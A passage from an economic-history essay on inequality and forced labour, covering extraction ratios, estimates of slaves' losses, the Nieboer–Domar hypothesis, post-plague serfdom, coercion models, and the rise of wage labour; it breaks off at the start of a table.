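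Draught animals help explain how land became the scarce factor. A family that farms with hoes can get a lot of food from a small plot by weeding and manuring it, but can't enlarge the plot without more people. With a team of oxen, the same number of people can plough much more land, though each hectare yields less. Oxen and fields can pass to the next generation, whereas strength and skill mostly cannot. Families without oxen may end up farming on terms set by others. Bogaard and colleagues cite records from Bronze Age Mesopotamia and Mycenaean Greece of elite households lending oxen to sharecroppers.

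Oxen saved labour for most of the year, but owners of large fields still needed people to bring in a harvest that was now much bigger. Bogaard and colleagues think landless workers or seasonal migrants did this work.

The Americas had no animals that pulled ploughs. Land-limited economies there relied on terraces, drainage and irrigation, which took a great deal of human labour to build. The Inca state, for example, moved whole groups of people to new places to farm and fight for it. These economies proved less durable than those of the eastern hemisphere. Inequality there tended to rise over the millennia after farming began, while in the western hemisphere it rose and then fell. This fits the idea that an elite with oxen had a more secure basis for its wealth than one that had to keep assembling people, though the hemispheres differed in many other ways.

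In some places, inequality varied with the form of government. Bogaard and colleagues compared sites under collective rule, where power was shared fairly widely, with sites under autocratic rule. Among land-limited sites in Europe, South America, western Asia and South Asia, those under collective rule had less inequality. In Mesoamerica and North America the researchers found no such effect, or the opposite one, and they found no consistent effect worldwide. Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were both very large cities, yet their houses were not especially unequal in size. The archaeologist Gary Feinman, who led another study using the same data, concludes in Field Museum's *Archaeologists measured and compared the size of 50,000 ancient houses* (2025) that high inequality is not inevitable in large societies.

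His conclusion about inequality does not carry over to exploitation. Bogaard and colleagues list Athens among the cities with relatively low inequality and collective government. They also list Thorikos, a town in the Athenian silver-mining district, where slaves dug the ore. Slaves often lived in their owners' houses, and a measure that compares houses cannot detect how people in the same house treat each other, including how wives and servants are treated.

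Comparing house sizes can also miss exploitation of a whole village. If every family has to send half its grain to a distant city, their houses may all be equally small. Bogaard and colleagues suspect something like this at several small Bronze and Iron Age sites in the Levant, which probably produced food for larger states. Conversely, a big house may only mean a big family. An average of 0.239 is well above zero, but differences in family size might account for part of it.

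Their definition of a labour-limited economy also creates a problem for studying slavery, because it counts only free labour as labour and treats slaves as wealth, like land or oxen. An economy with empty land and valuable slaves could therefore count as "land-limited". So the finding that land-limited sites are more unequal does not show that elites exploited people most where workers were plentiful.

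### The most that an elite could take

Where written records survive, researchers can estimate incomes instead of measuring houses, and can compare what elites took with the most they could have taken. *Pre-industrial Inequality* (Milanović, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) starts from the fact that an elite cannot keep taking more than the surplus over subsistence, so a poor economy cannot stay very unequal.

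To find the limit, let subsistence be s and let the average income be a times s. Suppose that everyone outside the elite receives exactly s, and that the elite makes up a fraction e of the population. The surplus per head of the whole population is (a − 1)s. Since the elite gets all of it, each of its members has (a − 1)s/e more than an ordinary person. With two groups, and equal incomes inside each, the Gini is the gap between their incomes, multiplied by both groups' shares of the population and divided by the average income:

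G = [(a − 1)s/e] × e(1 − e) / (as) = (a − 1)(1 − e)/a

As the elite gets smaller, e approaches zero and the maximum Gini approaches

(a − 1)/a

The highest Gini that can last is the surplus as a share of total income. In the village from the first section, people need 700 sacks of grain to live on and have 850 after setting some aside for seed and repairs. The Gini therefore cannot stay above 150/850, or about 18%, however much the lord wants to take.

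Milanović and colleagues illustrate the formula with a society of 100 people, each of whom needs 10 units of income to survive. If total income is 1,050 and 99 people receive 990 between them, the remaining person receives 60. The Gini is 4.7%, even though that person has taken the entire surplus. If total income rises to 2,000 and the other 99 stay at subsistence, the rich person receives 1,010 and the Gini rises to 49.5%.

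The extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by the maximum. Milanović and colleagues estimated it for 28 pre-industrial societies, mostly from social tables, which list a country's classes with their sizes and average incomes. Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688, for example, has 31 classes, from vagrants to lords. The researchers set subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living.

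The average Gini in these pre-industrial societies was 45.7%, against 41.1% in the modern countries that cover roughly the same territory. The extraction ratios differed far more, averaging about 77% in the pre-industrial societies and 44% in the modern countries around the year 2000. Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025), in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, later made more detailed estimates for ancient empires by building separate tables for each region.

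| Society | Extraction ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Han China, 2 CE | 80% | Alfani and colleagues |
| Roman Empire, about 165 | 69% | Alfani and colleagues |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 69% | Milanović and colleagues |
| Aztec Empire, about 1492 | 89% | Alfani and colleagues |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 113% | Milanović and colleagues |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 55% | Milanović and colleagues |
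| New Spain (mainly Mexico), about 1790 | 106% | Milanović and colleagues |
| Kingdom of Naples, 1811 | 54% | Milanović and colleagues |
| Java, 1924 | 48% | Milanović and colleagues |
| Brazil and South Africa, about 2000 | Just over 60% | Milanović and colleagues |
| China, 2001 | 46% | Milanović and colleagues |
| United States, 2000 | About 40% | Milanović and colleagues |
| Sweden, 2000 | Under 28% | Milanović and colleagues |

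Pre-industrial elites usually took much of what they could, but rarely all of it. Milanović and colleagues suggest that the threat of rebellion and the cost of policing restrained them. Ancient empires differed mostly in the share of income that went to the richest. According to Alfani and colleagues, the poorest half of the population received about a quarter of all income in each of the Roman, Han and Aztec empires, while the richest 1% received 19% in Rome, 26% in Han China and 42% among the Aztecs. The Aztec provinces that suffered the heaviest extraction were the ones that joined the Spanish invaders.

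Some ratios above 100% are probably errors. An extraction ratio divides one uncertain number by another, so if historians underestimate average income in a poor country, the maximum Gini will be too low and the ratio too high. But a ratio above 100% is possible, because people can live below subsistence for a while by selling what they own or by slowly starving. Milanović and colleagues note that Mughal India and New Spain were notoriously exploitative.

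The results also depend heavily on where subsistence is set. Alfani and colleagues' ratios correspond to a bare physical minimum of about $300, but they also discuss a more generous social minimum of $400. Using $400 would raise Rome's ratio from 69% to 83%, Han China's from 80% to about 103%, and the Aztec Empire's from 89% to about 119%. The order of the three stays the same, so their ranking is more reliable than the individual figures.

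The quality of the tables varies too. The tables for China in 1880 and New Spain list only three classes each, while the Brazilian census of 1872 lists 813 occupations. Milanović and colleagues assume that everybody in a higher class was richer than everybody in a lower one. This may be roughly true of lords and peasants, but it is wrong wherever a peasant was better off than a poor gentleman.

Milanović later expanded the set to 40 social tables in *Towards an explanation of inequality in pre-modern societies* (2016). He found that elites extracted more in colonies and less in densely populated countries. The density result is surprising because the house-size studies found more inequality where land was scarce. The findings may not contradict each other, because most of the countries with social tables had probably been land-limited for centuries, and the two methods measure different things.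 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that crowding always favours the rich.

The fall in the extraction ratio from 77% to 44% does not show that elites have lost power or become more generous. As a country grows richer, the maximum Gini approaches 100%, so the extraction ratio falls even if the distribution of income stays the same. A country with a Gini of 45% has an extraction ratio of 90% when its average income is twice subsistence, and 46% when it is fifty times subsistence. The elite may receive the same share of income in both cases, but in the richer one ordinary people are far from starvation, which matters enormously to them.

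Despite its name, the ratio also does not measure exploitation. A surgeon who earns ten times as much as a porter raises the ratio without taking anything from the porter. The ratio could even reach 100% if an elite owned an oil field that needed almost no workers and everyone else lived at subsistence on their own plots, because all the surplus would go to the elite. Wright might call this exclusion, but it would not be exploitation in his sense.

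### How much American slaves lost

A more direct approach is to compare what workers produced with what they received. Economists have done this most thoroughly for slavery in the United States, and their estimates still differ by a factor of about five.

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman put the average rate of expropriation at about 10%, so slaves would have received about nine-tenths of the income they produced. The figure is quoted in Libertarianism.org's review *Fogel & Engerman, "Time on the Cross"*. In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that slaves received only about half. Under Pigou's measure, which divides the missing pay by the pay received, the first estimate gives a rate of 11% and the second gives 100%. The imaginary weavers in the previous section, who were free to leave, had a rate of 10%.

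Much of the gap comes from the period each pair considered. Ransom and Sutch compared what slaves produced and consumed in a year. Fogel and Engerman followed slaves from birth and subtracted the cost of feeding children too young to work, including those who died before they could. They also discounted later income, as an investor would. At 10% interest, a dollar an owner takes from a thirty-year-old counts as less than six cents at that person's birth, while the cost of feeding an infant counts almost in full.

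This is a sensible way to calculate whether buying or raising slaves was a good investment, but a strange way to calculate what the slaves lost. It treats a child's food as a loan from the owner, to be repaid with interest, although the child's parents and other slaves had produced most of the income that paid for it. Without slavery, those parents could have fed their own children without owing the planter anything.

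Other economists also attacked the evidence in *Time on the Cross*. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, recalls that he and four colleagues tried to reproduce the book's main results and found errors in its mathematics, statistics and use of sources, nearly all of which favoured its conclusions. Sutch is not neutral, since he was a leading critic of the book and one of the two people behind the rival estimate. Still, more recent work tends to use the higher figure. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, adopt it and assume that in 1860 the average enslaved person, counting children, produced $60 a year and consumed $30.

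Hornbeck and Logan argue that both sides asked too narrow a question, because even slaves who received everything they produced would have been far worse off than free people. After emancipation, landowners had to offer about two and a half times the normal pay to get people to work in gangs as they had under slavery, and most freed people still refused. Free farm labour brought in about $40 a year per person, so Hornbeck and Logan put the cost of gang labour to the people who did it at $100 or more, well above the $60 they produced. Counting the rest of the time that slaves did not control raises the cost to $180.

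Their highest estimate is $420. It prices a life from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, and treats enslavement as comparable to losing a life. They admit that this could be too high or too low, and it is a big leap from a slightly riskier job to a lifetime of slavery. But the argument does not depend on this estimate, because the cost exceeds the product even in the lowest one.

The share of output that an exploiter takes is a poor guide to how much the exploited person loses. The Libertarianism.org review pointed out that the 1974 figure of 10% was lower than the income tax rates many free Americans paid, but added that few of them would have traded places with a slave.

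### Forced labour today

Slavery is now illegal almost everywhere, but forced labour continues. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, defines it as work that people do under threat of a penalty and did not volunteer for. ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global estimates of modern slavery* (2022) estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. It adds 22 million people in forced marriages, for a total of 49.6 million in what it calls modern slavery. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) reports that both forced labour and forced marriage had increased significantly over the previous five years. These are still the standard figures, and McKenzie's *Modern abolitionist movement needed to free the 50 million enslaved globally* used them in July 2026.

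The estimates combine 68 household surveys on forced labour and 75 on forced marriage with records of trafficking victims. Such surveys can easily miss people whose employers lock them up or who are afraid to answer. The forced labour estimate of 27.6 million is the better number to use for work. Many people in forced marriages also do unpaid work under threat, but the estimate of 22 million counts them because they were forced to marry, whatever work they do.

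The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that about 3.5 in every thousand people worldwide were in forced labour in 2021. In the United States in 1860, about 130 in every thousand people were enslaved, although their total number, around 4 million, was much smaller than the 2021 global figure. The comparison is loose because it sets the whole world against one of its largest slave societies, and because many people in forced labour today are not legally owned. The ILO's figure also leaves out people who take terrible jobs because they have no other way to feed themselves, unless someone also threatens them.

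States impose some forced labour, for example in prisons, but private employers and traffickers account for most of it. In 2024 the ILO estimated their illegal profits at $236 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from commercial sexual exploitation.

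## Why elites have used force to get labour

As Wright noted, forced labour is expensive because a master has to pay for supervision and the workers work grudgingly. An employer who can hire willing workers for little more than the cost of their food has no obvious reason to use force. The best-known economic theory of slavery and serfdom therefore concerns situations in which willing workers would have cost much more.

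### Free land and scarce workers

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Domar (1969) used Russia as his main example. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and could not pay its army out of taxes. It gave soldiers land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But the peasants could leave, and many moved to newly conquered land along the Volga, while great landowners lured others away with better terms. The soldiers pressed the government for help, and it gradually took away the peasants' right to move, so that peasants who had been free in 1550 were serfs by 1650.

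Suppose good land is free to anyone who wants to farm it, and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 50 of them to live. A landowner who wants the family to work for him must offer it 100 sacks, because it can grow that much by itself. The family would grow only 100 sacks on his land too, so he would have nothing left.

Now suppose the government gives all the land to a few landowners. The family has to work for one of them, but it can choose which. Land is still plentiful, so one more family adds nearly 100 sacks to any estate's harvest, and landowners who are short of workers bid against each other until they offer almost that much. The bidding stops only when the government also forbids the family to leave. The landlord can then give the family 50 sacks and keep the other 50. Domar thought that Russian serfs must have been about this productive, because they survived and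 multiplied while working for themselves half the time or less.

Domar concluded that a society can have any two of these, but never all three: free land, free workers, and a class of landowners who do not work. The American North had free land and free workers, and most of its farms were family farms. Muscovy had free land and idle landowners, so it needed serfs. In a crowded country, idle landowners can live off rent while workers remain free, because another family adds little to the harvest when every field already has enough workers. If the family adds only 52 sacks, competition will not push its pay above 52, and a landlord gains almost nothing by owning the family.

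This helps to explain why inequality and force do not always go together. Landowners in the land-limited economies of the previous section could grow rich without forcing anyone to stay, but in a labour-limited economy, people who want to live off others have to stop them from leaving.

The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had reached much the same conclusion in 1900, after surveying extensive anthropological evidence, so economists speak of the Nieboer–Domar hypothesis. Domar thought Nieboer had overstated the importance of free land. Without a government willing to hold people in place, free land produces independent farmers rather than serfs. Landlords can also impose serfdom after the free land has gone, as they did in Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century, provided workers still produce much more than they eat. Domar took the government's behaviour as given and admitted that this seriously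 weakened his model.

The historians Eltis and Engerman, in *Dependence, Servility, and Coerced Labor in Time and Space*, find the hypothesis persuasive but list three things it leaves unexplained:

- why some places had serfs and others had slaves
- why slavery never appeared in many societies with plenty of land, especially among hunter-gatherers
- why slavery ended in the Americas generations before settlers ran out of land

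Hunter-gatherers may be the easiest case to explain, because a mobile band has no guards to stop a captive from walking away. The foragers who did keep slaves, such as those of the Pacific Northwest Coast, lived in settled villages. The end of slavery in the Americas is harder to fit into this account, because politics, war and slave revolts had a great deal to do with it.

Some economists have doubted that serfdom in western Europe rested on force. Douglass North and Robert Thomas described it as a contract in which peasants worked for a lord in return for protection. Conning and Kevane (2005), in *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor*, report that the historian Robert Brenner replied, half-seriously, by comparing the lords' services to those of a protection racket. Peasants probably did value safety from raiders, but they could not choose who protected them, and they often needed protection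 from the lord himself.

### The Black Death in west and east

Between 1347 and 1351 the Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of the people in much of Europe. The survivors had far more land each, so by Domar's reasoning landowners should have wanted to tighten their hold on workers.

English elites tried to use the law to force people to work. Edward III's government issued an ordinance on labour in 1349, and Parliament followed it with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. These laws required people to work at the rates customary before the plague, made able-bodied people without land or a trade accept work offered to them, and punished workers who left before their term was up. This was labour coercion, because it threatened people with punishment to make them accept terms they would otherwise have refused.

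It did not hold wages down for long. Food was so expensive in the first decades after the plague that workers' real pay rose little, but by the middle of the fifteenth century an English labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before 1348. Serfdom gradually disappeared over the same period.

Domar conceded that his hypothesis was of little use here. He suggested that English landowners were too divided to restore serfdom. The plague had not emptied every estate equally, and a lord who had lost most of his tenants wanted other lords' tenants to be free to come to him. Domar also wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but the trade figures did not support this. English wool exports, including cloth, fell from 12 million pounds by weight in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

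The labour laws had the same weakness as any cartel. Landowners as a group would have gained if none of them had paid above the old rates, but any single landowner with a crop rotting in the field gained by paying more. The laws therefore also penalised employers who did so.

Serfdom grew harsher in eastern Europe. Between 1450 and 1500, the Bohemian crown and parliament passed laws that let landlords demand more labour and restrict migration (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, *Was Domar Right?*, 2021). Landlords in Poland, Prussia and Russia also tied peasants to the land, in what historians call the second serfdom. By the late eighteenth century, Europe probably had more serfs than ever before, according to Eltis and Engerman.

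Brenner centred a famous 1976 article on this contrast. He argued that scarcity of labour cannot explain either result, because the same loss of population led to freedom in the west and bondage in the east. He thought the outcome depended on the struggle between lords and peasants.

His objection is strong against the claim that scarcity always leads to force, but weaker against Domar, whose prediction applied only where the government served landowners and could tie peasants to the land. Klein and colleagues point out that eastern and western countries differed in these respects, so comparing them cannot show what scarcity does by itself. But this defence also weakens the hypothesis, because if scarcity leads to serfdom except where politics prevents it, the hypothesis predicts very little without a theory of the politics.

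### What an employer buys with force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how a scarcity of labour can either increase or reduce coercion, even where the law favours employers. In their model, an employer has a project that either succeeds or fails, such as a harvest worth V if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The worker's effort determines a, the chance of a good harvest. The burden of this effort on the worker, c(a), rises more and more steeply as the work gets harder.

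The employer begins by buying an amount of force, g. This could mean guards, guns or influence over the local court. He then offers the worker pay after a good harvest and punishment after a bad one. The worker can refuse and run, but suffers harm of g before getting away to the outside option, u. Refusing is therefore worth only

u − g

and the employer's offer has to be no better than this. The least that he can pay after a good harvest is

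w = c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a) + u − g

where c′(a) is the cost to the worker of a little more effort. The parts containing c are what it takes to get the worker to try this hard. A better outside option raises the wage by the same amount, and force lowers it by the same amount. The employer's expected profit is a(V − w), minus what he spends on force.

Each extra unit of force saves the employer one unit of pay after a good harvest, but nothing after a bad one, because he pays nothing then. Its average value is therefore a, the probability of a good harvest. He keeps buying force until the next unit costs more than that. Harder work makes good harvests more likely, so an employer who demands it has to pay more often and therefore buys more force. Force and effort are what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable.

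The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that an employer uses less force against workers who have somewhere better to go. Getting them to work hard is expensive, so he settles for less effort, and force then saves him less. The model also implies that a slave is worse off with a more productive master, who has more to gain from driving people hard. A market in slaves thus makes them worse off by moving them towards the masters who will coerce them most.

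When workers become scarce, employers produce less and the price of their output rises. This raises the value of a good harvest (V), which encourages force, as Domar thought. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn in towns or on vacant farms (u), which discourages force. Coercion increases if V rises by more than u, and decreases if u rises by more.

The table shows this calculation for an invented estate. It assumes that g units of force cost the employer g²/100, so he buys 50a units, and that the worker's cost of effort is −30 ln(1 − a). The plague is the same in both regions, but one has strong towns, and the other has weak towns and foreign buyers for its grain.

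| | Before the plague | After it, strong towns | After it, weak towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a good harvest (V) | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Worker's outside option (u) | 4 | 20 | 7 |
| V minus u | 56 | 45 | 73 |
| Chance of a good harvest (a) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Force the employer buys (g) | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Pay after a good harvest (w) | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| What refusing is worth (u − g) | −21 | 0 | −23 |

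Where towns are strong, the employer uses less force than before the plague and the worker is much better off. Where towns are weak, the employer uses more force and the worker is worse off. His pay after a good harvest rises from 30 to 35, but that does not make up for the harder work and the greater risk of punishment. High pay is therefore poor evidence that workers are not being forced.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is roughly what happened in Europe. The Black Death gave western peasants better alternatives, while in the east there were few towns to run to and western demand kept the price of grain high. This is plausible, as they say, but they did not measure either effect. The Statute of Labourers also fits awkwardly, because in the model English employers should have wanted less force after the plague, yet they asked Parliament for more. A possible reason is that employers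 in the model take workers' alternatives as given, whereas real employers can act together to make them worse.

The model bears on the continuity argument because employers in it use force only to get work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the work is worth more than the worker's outside option plus the cost of getting started. If it were worth so little that the employer wanted no effort, he would use no force. This result follows from how they set up the problem rather than from historical evidence. Force in the model only lowers the price of labour, so the model cannot show whether an elite that wanted no workers would use force for something else, such as clearing people off land.

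### Plague deaths in Estonia and villages in Bohemia

Comparing places under the same laws is a better test of whether scarcity leads to force. *Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) does this for Estonia, where a small German-speaking nobility ruled over Estonian serfs for centuries. Officials recorded how many days each serf household had to work on the lord's fields. Raster collected these figures for hundreds of manors after three plagues and compared them with changes in each manor's population.

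The last plague, from 1710 to 1712, killed an estimated 57% of Estonia's population. Some manors lost nobody, while on others every serf died. Raster found that within a county, neither roads, soil, density nor earlier labour dues predicted which manors suffered most, which makes the plague something like a natural experiment.

The table shows the days of work serfs owed each week per Haken of land (about six hectares). A typical household held between a quarter and half a Haken and shared the work among its members and hired hands. The last column shows how much more serfs owed on a manor whose population loss was greater by one standard deviation, a measure of how much manors differed.

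| Plague | Manors | Average days owed per Haken | Extra days where the loss was one standard deviation greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1601–06 | 99 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| 1657 | 240 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| 1710–12 | 460 | 27.5 | 2.2 |

Lords demanded more work where they had lost more workers, as Domar would have expected. The evidence is much better for the last plague, in 1710–12, than for the two earlier ones. Raster had no record of deaths from the earlier plagues and instead used the change in population between counts, but the average manor had more people at the second count than at the first. For 1710–12 there are records of who died, and when Raster used only the part of the population loss that these deaths predict, the estimated effect more than doubled. Population loss still accounts for only a small part of the differences between manors in how much work lords demanded.

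Estonian serfs had few places to go because the nobility controlled access to the towns and lords returned each other's runaways. Raster reports that labour scarcity increased coercion more where serfs had fewer alternatives, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts. After the nobles abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819, peasants could move but still owed labour for their land. Those who moved went to manors that demanded on average 2.28 fewer days a week per Haken, which suggests how much they disliked this work.

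Klein and colleagues compared Bohemian serf villages as they were in 1757. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives the number of villages as 11,349. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour. The effect was modest for human working time but much larger when the researchers also counted the draught animals that serfs had to bring.

The Bohemian study relies on the assumption that a landlord's demand for labour did not affect the amount of land per worker in a village. Klein and colleagues defend this by pointing out that serfs needed the landlord's consent to move, even to another village on the same estate, and that farm sizes changed only after slow negotiation. The assumption seems reasonable over a few years, but less so over a few generations. The study also tests only Domar's idea, and not Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because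 the data needed to measure that model's two effects separately do not survive.

Both studies find that scarcity increased coercion, but both examine places where landlords already had the power to coerce. They cannot show that scarcity creates this power where landlords lack it.

### Sugar and cotton

Emancipation in the 1830s ended the legal right of planters in the British Caribbean to own their workers. The economists Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler studied what followed in 14 sugar colonies. The economics site VoxEU reports that sugar exports fell dramatically where freed people had alternatives to plantation work. Plantations continued to prosper in Antigua and Barbados, where geography left few alternatives.

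The difference fits Domar's rule. Estates already covered nearly all the usable land in Barbados, so planters there could have landless workers without owning them. In colonies with empty land, freed people could grow their own food, so planters tried to stop them, for example by having squatters evicted. Dippel, Greif and Trefler found that where planters' political power declined, wages rose and fewer people went to prison. Planters evidently still wanted to coerce people after slavery ended, and their success depended on how much control they had over the government.

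Conning and Kevane describe a less overt way to limit workers' alternatives, in which landlords rent plots only to people who also agree to work on the estate. A poor family may sensibly accept, since it would otherwise get no plot. But if every landlord insists on the same terms, nobody can sell their labour to the highest bidder, and all the families may end up poorer than if such contracts were illegal.

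American slavery is a different puzzle, because slaves were not cheap to buy. Bourne, an economic historian, puts the market value of all the slaves in the South just before the Civil War at between $3.1 and $3.6 billion, and notes that owners earned about the same return on them as on other assets. Domar had earlier explained that buyers bid up the price of a slave until it roughly equals all the profit they expect to make from that person's lifetime of work. A planter who buys at this price makes only an ordinary return and may well complain that slavery hardly pays, because the gains have gone to whoever owned the slave when the price rose.

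*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) summarises the economist Suresh Naidu's 2020 explanation of why planters bought slaves instead of hiring poor free workers. Free workers care where and for whom they work, so a planter had to raise everybody's pay to attract one more, which is the problem Robinson described. If ten free workers earn $100 a year each and an eleventh will come only for $105, the eleventh costs the planter $155: $105 in wages and $5 more for each of the others. A planter buying slaves could get an eleventh at the same price as the tenth, and did not have to persuade anybody to come.

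Francis (2025) argues, by contrast, that slavery provided relatively cheap farm labour in parts of the South where white Americans preferred not to settle. He finds that farm values in the slave states fell relative to the national average after abolition. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a slave could be expensive compared with a free labourer in Ohio and still cheap compared with what a free labourer would have demanded to work in a malarial swamp. Allen and colleagues found that in 1860 free people tended to avoid malarial places, while owners were more likely to put slaves there. Owners also kept more slaves in places far from the northern border, where escape was harder.

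Allen and colleagues also simulated an 1860 economy without slavery. Total output rose by 9.1%, while farm output in the South fell by 29% and slaveholders' profits disappeared. The simulation assumes that the economy would have been efficient without slavery and that freed people would have behaved just as free people did, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the loss of profits explains why owners did not give up slavery even though it was inefficient.

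Domar made the same point with the example of a single owner. Suppose a free worker would produce $60 a year and cost $45 in wages, while a slave produces $50 and costs $20 to keep. The country loses $10 of output a year for every slave, but the owner makes $30 from the slave and would make only $15 from the free worker, so he will defend slavery regardless of the loss to others.

Technology can make forced labour more or less profitable. Domar's example was the cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from its seeds and made slavery much more profitable. Because cleaning cotton now took less labour, the crop was worth growing in far more places, and planters still needed people to pick it.

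Owners sometimes gave up force for their own benefit. Conning and Kevane argue that landlords may choose not to enslave people when the work depends on talents and skills that people use only if they have a reason to. In Bohemia, according to Klein and colleagues, landlords used forced labour for simple tasks that were easy to supervise and hired servants and labourers for work that needed more care. Even people who had the power to coerce workers seem to have weighed the costs of coercion against the returns.

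### Forced labour for punishment, terror and status

Some forced labour never had much to do with the value of the work, so forced labour might not disappear once machines can do the same work for less. It should disappear if elites use force only when labour is worth more than the cost of compelling it.

Even today, a substantial part of forced labour does not make money for private employers or traffickers, though most does. In an older ILO estimate that Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite, states held 20% of the people in forced labour, mostly in military service.

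Convicts are the clearest exception. Eltis and Engerman argue that states never imprisoned people mainly for their labour, and that few schemes to use convict labour seem to have covered their costs. Australia comes closest to a counterexample. Shortly before Britain stopped sending convicts there, they made up about as large a share of the population as slaves had in South Carolina less than a century earlier, and they built many of the colony's roads and public works. But Britain had transported them to punish and get rid of them.

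The Soviet state ran its labour camps for both economic and political reasons. About 18 million people passed through them between 1930 and Stalin's death in 1953, felling timber, mining gold and digging canals where few people would have gone willingly. These conditions resembled those in Domar's theory, since land was plentiful, workers were scarce and the state wanted things built. But the state arrested many of these people because it saw them as enemies, often taking engineers and farmers from work where they had been more useful. Historians who studied the camps' records after the Soviet Union fell found that many camps relied on subsidies. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors released more than a million prisoners and abandoned several of the largest construction projects, including a railway across the Arctic.

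Guards in Nazi concentration camps sometimes made prisoners carry stones from one place to another and then back again. In *The Order of Terror*, the sociologist Wolfgang Sofsky argues that such work was mainly a way to break and kill people. The camps did supply workers to the arms industry later in the war, but carrying stones back and forth produced nothing, so a machine that could move them more cheaply would not have spared anyone.

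Status is a different kind of motive for forcing people to work. Adam Smith thought that slaves' work usually cost more than free people's, and that slavery survived because of man's "love to domineer", as Eltis and Engerman recall. He added that planters could indulge this taste only if their crop was profitable enough, so sugar and tobacco planters could afford slaves but grain farmers could not. This may also explain why northern American farmers with plenty of free land used so few slaves, which puzzled Domar.

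Domar himself acknowledged that owners might keep slaves for prestige after the slaves had stopped being profitable. In Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's standing depends less on his land than on how many "souls", or male serfs, he owns. Some of the richest nobles kept serf orchestras and theatres.

A noble with a serf orchestra did, in a sense, value the musicians' labour, but he also enjoyed owning them, and no machine could have given him that. If Smith was right, people can more easily afford this kind of domination as they grow richer, even when the work itself is no longer worth the cost. It is probably more limited than domination for profit, because a noble could enjoy only so many musicians, while a planter with empty land and a market for sugar could use as many workers as he could buy.

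## How the capacity to work came to be sold for wages

Under serfdom, a Russian noble could own the musicians in his orchestra. Most employers today pay workers for their time, and the workers can quit. People have hired workers since ancient times, but hiring became the usual way to get work done only in the last few centuries. For much of that period, British employers could have workers jailed for leaving their jobs.

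### Labour and labour power

Marx defined labour power as all the mental and physical abilities a person uses to produce something useful. Labour is the work itself. He compared labour power to the ability to digest, and labour to digestion, which takes more than a good stomach. Similarly, a weaver needs a loom and yarn to weave.

A wage worker sells labour power for a limited time. Someone who sold it for life would become a slave, and Marx noted that several countries limited the length of labour contracts for this reason. Employers in Mexico got around these limits by giving workers advances that had to be repaid through work. The debts passed from parents to children, so whole families became property in practice.

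Marx called the wage worker "free in the double sense". Workers are legally free to sell their labour power, and they are also free of property, with no tools or materials and nothing to live on while they make something to sell. This distinguishes them from slaves, who have no legal right to sell their labour power, and from peasants with good farms, who can live without selling it. Marx insisted that the division between owners of money and owners of nothing but their labour power came from history, not nature, and he thought it belonged to only one period.

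He expected wages to cover roughly what it costs to maintain workers and raise the children who will replace them. That cost exceeds what bare survival requires, because it depends partly on what workers in a given country have come to expect. If English weavers regard leather shoes as a necessity, their labour power costs more than that of weavers who go barefoot.

An employer who pays a weaver for a ten-hour day buys the weaver's time, but no particular amount of cloth. The wage is the same whether the weaver works hard or slowly, so the employer's profit depends on how much the weaver does after they have agreed on the wage. Workers also face a risk, since they usually get paid after they have done the work and may lose the money if the employer goes bankrupt.

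Much of what managers do is try to close the gap between the hours they buy and the effort they get. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* traces theories of how they try. In the 1970s Harry Braverman argued that managers split skilled jobs into simple steps and keep the planning for themselves, which makes workers cheaper and easier to control. Richard Edwards distinguished control by a foreman's threats, by machines that set the pace, and by company rules that reward obedience with promotion. Andrew Friedman pointed out that some managers instead give workers leeway, hoping they will use it for the firm's benefit. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers treated beating their quotas as a game, so managers had little need for threats to make them work hard.

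### Wage work before capitalism

The laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon around 1750 BC, set daily rates in silver for hired labourers, with higher pay in the first five months of the year. In Athens, building accounts from the late fifth century BC record citizens, resident foreigners and slaves working together on the Erechtheion, a temple on the Acropolis, often for the same wage of one drachma a day. Owners could keep their slaves' pay.

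The historian Jan Lucassen has looked for wage work in places that left few such records. He treats large numbers of small coins as a clue, because an employer who pays by the day or week needs coins worth about a day's or a week's wage, while merchants and tax collectors can manage with larger ones. This evidence is indirect, since people also use small coins to buy bread. His *Outlines of a History of Labour* surveys the origins of six main types of labour relations, including free wage labour.

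This history shows that people can work for wages for thousands of years without wage labour becoming the normal way to produce things for sale. It doesn't refute Marx, who was writing about economies where it had.

In 2007 the International Institute of Social History in Amsterdam set up a project to classify how people worked worldwide in 1500, 1650, 1800, 1900 and 2000. *The Global Collaboratory on the History of Labour Relations, 1500-2000* (Hofmeester, Lucassen and colleagues, 2015) explains the project's scheme, which sorts everyone in a population into four main categories.

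| Category | Whom people work for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
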